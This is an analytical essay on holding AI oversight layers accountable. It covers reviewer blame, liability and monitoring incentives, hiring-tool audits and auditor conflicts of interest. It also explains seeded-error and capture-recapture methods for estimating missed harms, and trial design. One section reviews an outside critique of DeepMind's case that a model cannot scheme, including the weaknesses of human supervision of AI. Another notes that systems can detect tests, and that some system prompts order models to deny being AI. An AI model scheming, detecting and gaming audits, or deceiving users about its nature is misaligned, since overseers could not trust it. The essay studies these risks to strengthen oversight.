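A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person working with it can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver was supposed to be watching the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had apparently been looking at her phone, so she wasn't blameless, but Uber had given one person the job of staying alert in a car that drove itself most of the time.

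The invented service from earlier shows how this could happen to people who check chatbot answers. Each of its 53 reviewers sees about 960 flagged answers a day, of which 17 are harmful. Each reviewer recognises 70% of the harmful ones, about twice the share the physicians recognised, but still releases five a day. If one of those answers kills someone, management can see from the log which reviewer approved it. Management could dismiss that reviewer and announce that it has dealt with the problem, although every other reviewer makes the same number of mistakes.

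Holding reviewers partly responsible may give them more reason to be careful. That is a reasonable argument for blaming someone who had the time, knowledge and authority to stop the answer and ignored an obvious danger. It is much less convincing for someone with 30 seconds per answer and no access to the relevant rule. The employer often pays the damages, but the reviewer can still lose their job or, as in Arizona, be convicted of a crime.

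Article 26 of the AI Act should help because it makes the organisation responsible for giving reviewers training, authority and support. Good records would also help. If OpenAI's reviewers recommended calling the police about Van Rootselaar, as the plaintiffs allege, their notes would shift the blame from them towards the people who had the final say.

### The incentive not to look

In Florida, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is much harder to make about Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI's systems flagged her account and its staff reviewed it. A cynical company might conclude that flagging fewer people is legally safer.

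Whether that conclusion is correct depends on the legal rule. Suppose ten users of a service will attack someone. A provider that monitors its users spots eight of them and reports seven, and the police stop all seven. It wrongly decides not to report the eighth. Another provider doesn't monitor anyone.

| Provider | Attacks | Attacks it is liable for if only known dangers count | Attacks it is liable for if it should have known |
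|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't monitor | 10 | 0 | 8 |

If providers are liable only for dangers they actually knew about, the careful provider pays for one attack and the careless one pays nothing, despite having seven more attacks. The incentive reverses if providers are also liable for dangers that reasonable monitoring would have revealed. Courts would then have to decide what monitoring is reasonable, which is difficult when companies rarely publish detection rates and a small developer may not be able to afford what a large one can.

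American lawmakers have already dealt with the legal risk that reviewing content can create. In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. An earlier court had found CompuServe not liable because it didn't review what it carried. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The law also protects many services that don't moderate, so it removed a penalty for moderating without creating much of a duty to moderate. Whether it covers text that a company's own chatbot writes is disputed.

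A legislature could protect reasonable, good-faith reports to the police without also protecting providers that never monitor for harm. Under some laws, ignorance already gives providers little protection. An operator without a suicide-prevention protocol violates California's SB 243 whether or not it knew that a particular user was suicidal. Liability under the EU's product liability rules doesn't depend on what the company knew either.

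Companies can also have reasons other than liability to keep quiet. In April 2026, Jones and Jones reported for Reuters that the first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege OpenAI's leaders didn't call the police because doing so would have revealed how many violent conversations ChatGPT has and put a stock market listing worth nearly $1 trillion at risk. OpenAI denies that public relations influenced its decisions. But a company could have this motive even with complete legal immunity, so immunity alone wouldn't ensure that it reports what it finds.

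### What closer monitoring costs users

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their families. To warn someone about a dangerous user, a provider has to keep the conversation, know whose it is, and usually let an employee read it. Improving detection by using longer histories means storing more private conversation. Some users may respond by saying less, including people who have violent or suicidal thoughts and want help with them. No experiment described here measures how many would.

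People outside the company can also obtain the records. In the stalking case, the former girlfriend's lawyers received the man's chat logs. Van Rootselaar's full history runs to more than 4,000 pages and 29,000 messages, and OpenAI asked Corley to keep it sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she rejected arguments based on the Canadian police investigation, privacy in British Columbia, and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that limits when providers may disclose people's messages. She wrote that OpenAI had "not shown the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT", as quoted in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The Act may still protect some chats, but users would be unwise to assume that chats have the same protection as email.

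Companies can also use privacy to protect themselves. British Columbia's government opposed the secrecy that OpenAI wanted. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that since February the province's privacy commissioner has been seeking records about the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the order to give them to the commissioner. The commissioner wants to know how the chatbot used personal information in its responses and whether those responses could influence behaviour.

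How much privacy users lose depends on what the monitoring is for. A pre-delivery check can withhold a dangerous answer without using the user's name, and the software can then delete the text, but reporting a threat to the police requires identifying the user and keeping a record. A provider could therefore check every answer automatically, let staff read only the few conversations that pass a high threshold, and log each time they open one.

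Deletion is harder to get right. If OpenAI had erased flagged conversations after 30 days, it would have protected the privacy of many people who were never going to hurt anyone, but it would also have destroyed the June 2025 evidence long before the shooting the following February. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period would also have run out by then. Keeping escalated cases for several years, together with the reviewers' reasons, would preserve the most important evidence while letting the company delete nearly everything else. Those files would still include many people the system had flagged by mistake.

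## Outside audits and outcome studies that could show whether it works

Reviewers' notes on escalated cases do little for users unless somebody outside the organisation reads them. Outside auditors have found many faults in AI systems and in companies' claims about them, but none of the AI audits described below measured whether people suffered less harm afterwards. Economists have measured this for audits of factory pollution in India, and an organisation could run a similar study of an auditing layer.

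### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools rather than chatbots, is one of the few AI audit laws old enough for researchers to have studied its results. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen candidates have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and gender bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

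For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of these employers had no vacancies that the law would cover, but the results are similar without them. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city's jurisdiction, the students found 14 reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, which applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same tool, and only the one that gives its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. A missing report could also mean that the employer has no such tool or that the students didn't find the right page. Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish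 them, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. *Null Compliance* concludes that, as a result, researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 44 published reports containing 116 audits. The audits' main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and 53% of the audits had at least one. This is consistent with *Null Compliance*, where nearly all the individual ratios were above 0.8, because one report can contain about 30 ratios. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing evidence that its tool may discriminate.

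In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be from 40 in 120 to 60 in 120, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because it puts all unknown applicants in one group. When they assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

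Some audits had little to do with how the employer used the tool. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains none of its own data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor "passed" tools even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything.

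The city's enforcement was weak too. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale expects it to enforce more aggressively in general (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

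Outsiders could criticise these audits only because Local Law 144 required employers to publish them. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its civil rights law has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

### What outsiders have found in AI companies' claims

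A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it wasn't good enough at hiding what it did or at understanding its own situation. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed this argument as outsiders in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months and had little contact with the company.

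One of their objections is to DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind compared the model with its employees and reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe damage. The reviewers reply that DeepMind never specified what this supervision involves. An AI system also works faster than an employee, may make the same mistake in many places at once, and can produce more than people have time to read. Its human supervisors are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure.

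The reviewers add that ordinary supervision doesn't always stop people from causing severe harm either. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent erroneous orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The case shows that severe harm can get past normal controls even when nobody is hiding anything, but because it was an accident, it provides little evidence of how well supervision would catch a saboteur.

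The other main objection for auditing layers is that product tests alone are not enough. A test shows how a model behaved on certain tasks at one time. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, companies also have to show that they design, change and supervise their products properly. Besides checking an auditing layer's detection rate, an auditor should therefore ask who can change the threshold, whether anyone retests the layer after a model update, and what happens when reviewers fall behind.

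Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to counter a developer's optimism but could bias them the other way. They worked from public documents and couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release the model. Finding gaps in the argument is useful, but they didn't try to measure whether it made anyone safer.

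The evidence for broader assurance methods is at a similar stage. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The method found problems specific to each system, but its designers applied it themselves. The researchers use "audit" for a mostly retrospective judgment of results, and "assurance" for a more constructive process that can run throughout development and may be voluntary. Organisations that want to improve will probably prefer assurance, but users need the most protection from organisations that don't want to know about their problems.

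Outside auditors can also question rules that an organisation takes for granted in its own checks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer gives the model and that users normally can't see. Nearly all the products had at least one instruction that protected users, but roughly 40% also had at least one that worked against users, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. A pre-delivery check written by the same company would probably pass an answer that obeyed this order. A bad instruction isn't proof of harm, though, because the model may not follow it or the situation it covers may never come up.

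Auditors also need to ask exactly how cases reach human reviewers. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight setups of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament by topic. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent answers with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of them under one setup and 41.0% under another. Some setups wrote out their reasoning first, so the software may have read the score before the model reached its answer, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, an auditor told only that "uncertain answers go to a human" learns very little about how many answers people would review. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and human oversight but don't consistently require organisations to report how they choose cases for review.

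### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories have to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. The factory used to choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system.

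The two-year experiment included 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, moved to the new system and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. Instead, auditors were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then did back-checks, returning to some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

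Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

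This is much stronger evidence than any of the AI audits provide. Because the plants that changed systems were chosen at random, the difference in pollution is unlikely to have another cause. But the experiment can't clearly show how much each part of the reform contributed, since the regulator introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together.

More checking doesn't necessarily have the same effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, in which the same economists and the regulator doubled the inspection rate at some plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections were random, and they found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants that officials had chosen themselves.

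### What carries over to AI

Employers covered by Local Law 144 choose and pay their own auditors, so those auditors have the same conflict of interest as the ones in Gujarat. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every deploying organisation and assign the auditors itself. This should be feasible for thousands of employers or hospitals. It would be harder for the few companies that build the most capable models, because few auditors have the expertise to examine those models, and many who do may have worked for one of the companies.

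Back-checks would also work well for AI audits. A second team could label a random sample of the answers that the first auditor had labelled, without seeing the first labels. The Comptroller's review in New York was effectively a back-check on the city, and it found 17 problems where the city had found one. Both teams need complete records, because neither can label an answer that the log omits.

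The organisation also mustn't be able to recognise the test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A chatbot company could apply stricter checks to an auditor's accounts, so auditors should also sample the responses ordinary users received.

Other conditions in Gujarat are harder to reproduce. Technicians can measure particles and compare the result with a legal limit, but judging whether an answer about self-harm is harmful takes expertise, and honest experts often disagree, as the clinicians in OpenAI's evaluation did. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants when an honest report showed they had exceeded the limit. If nobody has to act on an honest report about a chatbot, paying the auditor differently may improve the report without helping users.

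### Planting known errors in the queue

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest needs a way to find out what the auditing layer misses. One way is to place known faulty items, called seeded errors, among real ones and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Suppose an organisation plants 200 faulty drafts and its reviewers catch 140. Their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 76%. If it planted only 50 and they caught 35, the interval would run from about 56% to 81%. Getting within three percentage points either way takes about 900 planted drafts. In the invented service from earlier, each reviewer sees about 960 flagged answers a day, so planting ten faulty drafts a day among them would give a 200-draft estimate of one reviewer's rate within a month.

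The organisation can test the whole layer by planting the errors before the automated check instead. Suppose it plants 1,000 in the invented service, the check flags 900 and reviewers block 630. The layer's detection rate is 63%, with an interval from 60% to 66%. If reviewers also block 630 real harmful drafts that day, there were probably about 630 ÷ 0.63 = 1,000 in total, of which 370 got through. Given the interval, between about 325 and 420 got through.

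This calculation works only if the seeds are as hard to catch as real errors. Old incidents make poor seeds because the organisation has probably already adjusted its checks to catch them. Correct answers with one fact changed, such as the income limit for tax-free childcare, would work better. The organisation should also plant some correct drafts, because a reviewer who suspects a test could catch every seed by objecting to everything.

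Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. When a larger share of the queue is faulty, reviewers have good reason to object more readily, so a detection rate measured during a week of heavy seeding may not last once the seeding ends. An organisation that seeds all the time could keep the higher detection rate, though with more false alarms. The software also has to remove every seed before delivery, including the ones reviewers approve, because a delivered seed could harm somebody.

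### Estimating what nobody caught

Planted errors can test a detector only on the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If two detectors independently search the same real answers, auditors can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

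Suppose an automated check finds 80 harmful answers in a sample, and a team of experts who haven't seen its results finds 60. They have 40 in common. The check therefore found 40 of the experts' 60, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the harmful answers, and that came to 80, there must be 120 in total:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both = (80 × 60) ÷ 40 = 120

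Together they found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different harmful answers, so they missed an estimated 20. The 95% interval for the total, which accounts only for chance, is about 105 to 134.

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. If another 80 harmful answers were too well disguised for either the check or the experts to recognise, the counts would still be 80, 60 and 40, and the estimate would still be 120. But the true total would be 200, with 100 missed instead of 20.

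Yang's tests of checks on AI agents show how serious this is, because the true number of harmful actions is known to be 560. The table applies the formula to counts reconstructed from the published miss rates.

| Pair of checks | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models as judges | 501 | 501 | 471 | 2 | 29 |
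| A language model and fixed text patterns | 501 | 485 | 433 | 8 | 7 |

The method would have missed nearly all of the problem with two similar judges, but it worked very well with two checks of different kinds. The organisation wouldn't normally know what is in the last column, so it couldn't tell which case it was in.

Yorke's experiment gives another reason not to use several versions of one model. All eight setups gave the same topic for roughly 900 of the questions, but the human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of these. An organisation that reviewed only the questions on which the setups disagreed would miss these 191, which make up about half of the differences between the main setup and the human coders. Some may be the coders' mistakes, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer models can share errors too.

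The best second detector is therefore one that works differently from the first, such as an expert with access to the tax rules or a later record of what happened to the user. Even then, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, because every detector tends to miss very well-hidden errors.

### Reports from users

Users sometimes notice harm that every check missed, but the number of reports means little without a denominator, such as the number of answers delivered. If a service receives 30 reports in a month with 30 million answers and 45 in a month with 60 million, the count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 1 to 0.75 per million answers.

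The rate also depends on how many harmed users report. If one in 50 does, 30 reports represent 1,500 people. If a clearer button raises that to one in 25, reports will double without any change in harm. To estimate the share who report, the organisation could contact a random sample of users some weeks later and ask what happened. If it finds 40 people who lost money because of a wrong answer, and two of them had reported it, the share is about 5%, though it could plausibly be from below 1% to 17%.

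People also need a working way to report harm. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's auditors in New York called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so it could easily have mistaken a lack of complaints for compliance. Any organisation can run the same test by having outsiders submit complaints and counting how many reach someone who can act.

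Some harm will still go unreported, because people may not know that a chatbot was involved. A reporting route should at least accept complaints from people without an account, such as the tenant in the earlier eviction example. Reports are most useful for discovering new kinds of failure, which the organisation can add to its seeded errors.

### Comparing users with and without the layer

None of these methods shows whether users are better off. Finding out requires comparing similar people with and without the layer, or with a stronger and a weaker version of it, and counting the harm in each group.

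The simplest way is to assign users at random. If n is the number of users needed in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the layer, then:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose one user in 10,000 suffers serious harm without the layer and one in 20,000 with it. The organisation would need about 470,000 users in each group. About 47 users would suffer serious harm in the group without the layer, and about 24 in the group with it.

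A service with millions of users could do this, but most hospitals and councils couldn't. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more users. If the layer prevented only 10% of the harm instead of half, each group would need about 15 million.

A change in the answers themselves is much easier to detect. In the invented service, the layer reduces the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.037%. Experts could detect this by reading about 27,000 answers from each group, which would take 450 hours in total at 30 seconds per answer. The organisation would then know that fewer harmful answers reach users, but not what users did with them or how much harm came from wrongly blocked answers.

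A staggered introduction suits an organisation that plans to give everyone the safeguard eventually. A health service with 40 clinics could switch it on in four more clinics each month, in an order drawn by lot. For most of the ten months, researchers could compare clinics that have the safeguard with clinics still waiting for it. They need to compare them in the same month because a new model or a flu outbreak could change the rate of harm everywhere. The study also needs more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. In an ordinary comparison of clinics with 1,000 patients each, a correlation of 0.001 between the outcomes of patients at the same clinic roughly doubles the number needed.

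Researchers need to measure harm the same way in both groups, using a source that doesn't depend on the auditing layer, such as hospital records, benefit decisions or interviews with users. If they counted the layer's flags instead, the group without the layer would have none and would look perfectly safe.

### An AI check in Nairobi's clinics

One large study has come close to this. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Penda had added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. As a clinician recorded a visit, an OpenAI model checked the notes and decisions, showing green for no concerns, yellow for optional advice, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician had to look at. The clinician still made the final decision.

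Researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI tool that checked their work. Independent physicians then rated the records of more than 5,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Here an AI checks people, the reverse of most auditing layers, but the study still tests whether a second check reduces errors in real use.

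The way Penda introduced the tool seems to have mattered. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in the AI group ended with a red warning unresolved. After Penda coached the clinicians and tracked their responses, that share fell to about 20%. An auditor who tested only the software wouldn't have noticed this change.

It is less clear whether patients recovered better. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting a real difference of that size would take about 24,000 patients per group, more than the study would have had even if every patient had answered. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so a study can show a large drop in errors but no measurable effect on health.

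Two other problems make the reduction in errors less certain. The physicians judged written records, so they may partly have rewarded better notes instead of better care. Researchers from Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and both organisations would benefit from a good result. PATH, a global health non-profit, has since set up a further randomised trial of the tool that focuses on patient outcomes. This trial is better suited to showing whether the check prevents harm, if it includes enough patients.

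### Is it right to withhold a safeguard?

If the layer in the example halves serious harm, a trial that withholds it from 470,000 people will leave about 24 of them with harm that it would have prevented, and they will gain nothing in return. But the trial's results could help a service with 50 million users prevent about 2,500 cases, either by keeping the layer if it works or by building a better one if it doesn't.

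Medical researchers usually accept a comparison like this only when experts are uncertain which group will do better. Such uncertainty is reasonable for many AI checks, because a check can also harm people by blocking useful answers or by making users and staff less careful. But when there is good evidence that a safeguard works, researchers shouldn't withhold it for a study, for example by removing crisis resources from suicidal users to measure how many die.

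Running a check and ignoring its result is also morally different from not running it. In Nairobi, the software assessed visits in the comparison group too, but didn't show clinicians its warnings. This gave the researchers a fair comparison, and those patients received the care they would have had anyway. But if an organisation did this with a chatbot, it could have a record of a life-threatening answer that it knowingly let through. A better design would block the most dangerous answers in both groups and randomise only what happens to the rest. The trial then couldn't measure how much the layer helps in the most dangerous cases, but that loss is probably worth accepting.

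Organisations can often avoid withholding protection from users by comparing the current layer with a stricter one, or by introducing the layer in stages when they don't have enough reviewers to cover everybody at once. An independent committee should watch the results and stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. Users should know about the trial and be able to refuse, even though those who refuse may differ from those who stay. A trial is easier to justify when the organisation can repair the harm, for example by refunding a parent for a wrong answer about childcare, than when a user could die.

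### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

After a disappointing result, an organisation can usually find a reason to discount it, such as unrealistic seeds, overly strict experts or unusual users. Some of these reasons will be good, but they are much more convincing if the organisation gave them before it saw the result. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues think DeepMind's safety case should have explained what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

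The invented service could publish a table like this before it collects any data:

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The layer stops at least 60% of harmful drafts | 1,000 new seeded errors | It stops fewer than 570 |
| At most 0.05% of delivered answers are harmful | Experts read 30,000 delivered answers, chosen at random | They find 24 or more harmful answers |
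| Complaints reach someone who can act | Outsiders submit 100 test complaints | More than ten get lost |
| The layer halves serious harm | Randomised introduction with 470,000 users in each group | About as many people suffer harm with the layer as without it |

The exact figures are a matter of judgment, but each test also needs a result that would support the claim, because failing to disprove it is weak evidence that it is true. In the sample of 30,000 answers, seven or fewer harmful ones would support the 0.05% claim, and eight to 23 would leave it open. If the true rate is 0.037%, the experts will find about 11 harmful answers on average, so the service would probably need a larger sample to get a clear result.

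If 47 people suffered harm in each group of the randomised comparison, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the layer halves harm. But the result would still be compatible with a reduction of a quarter, so it wouldn't prove the layer useless.

The organisation should also name the people who will decide what counts as harmful, and say what it will do if a claim fails. In this example, if the experts find 26 harmful answers, the service should withdraw its 0.05% claim, even if its managers later find a good reason to reclassify three of them.
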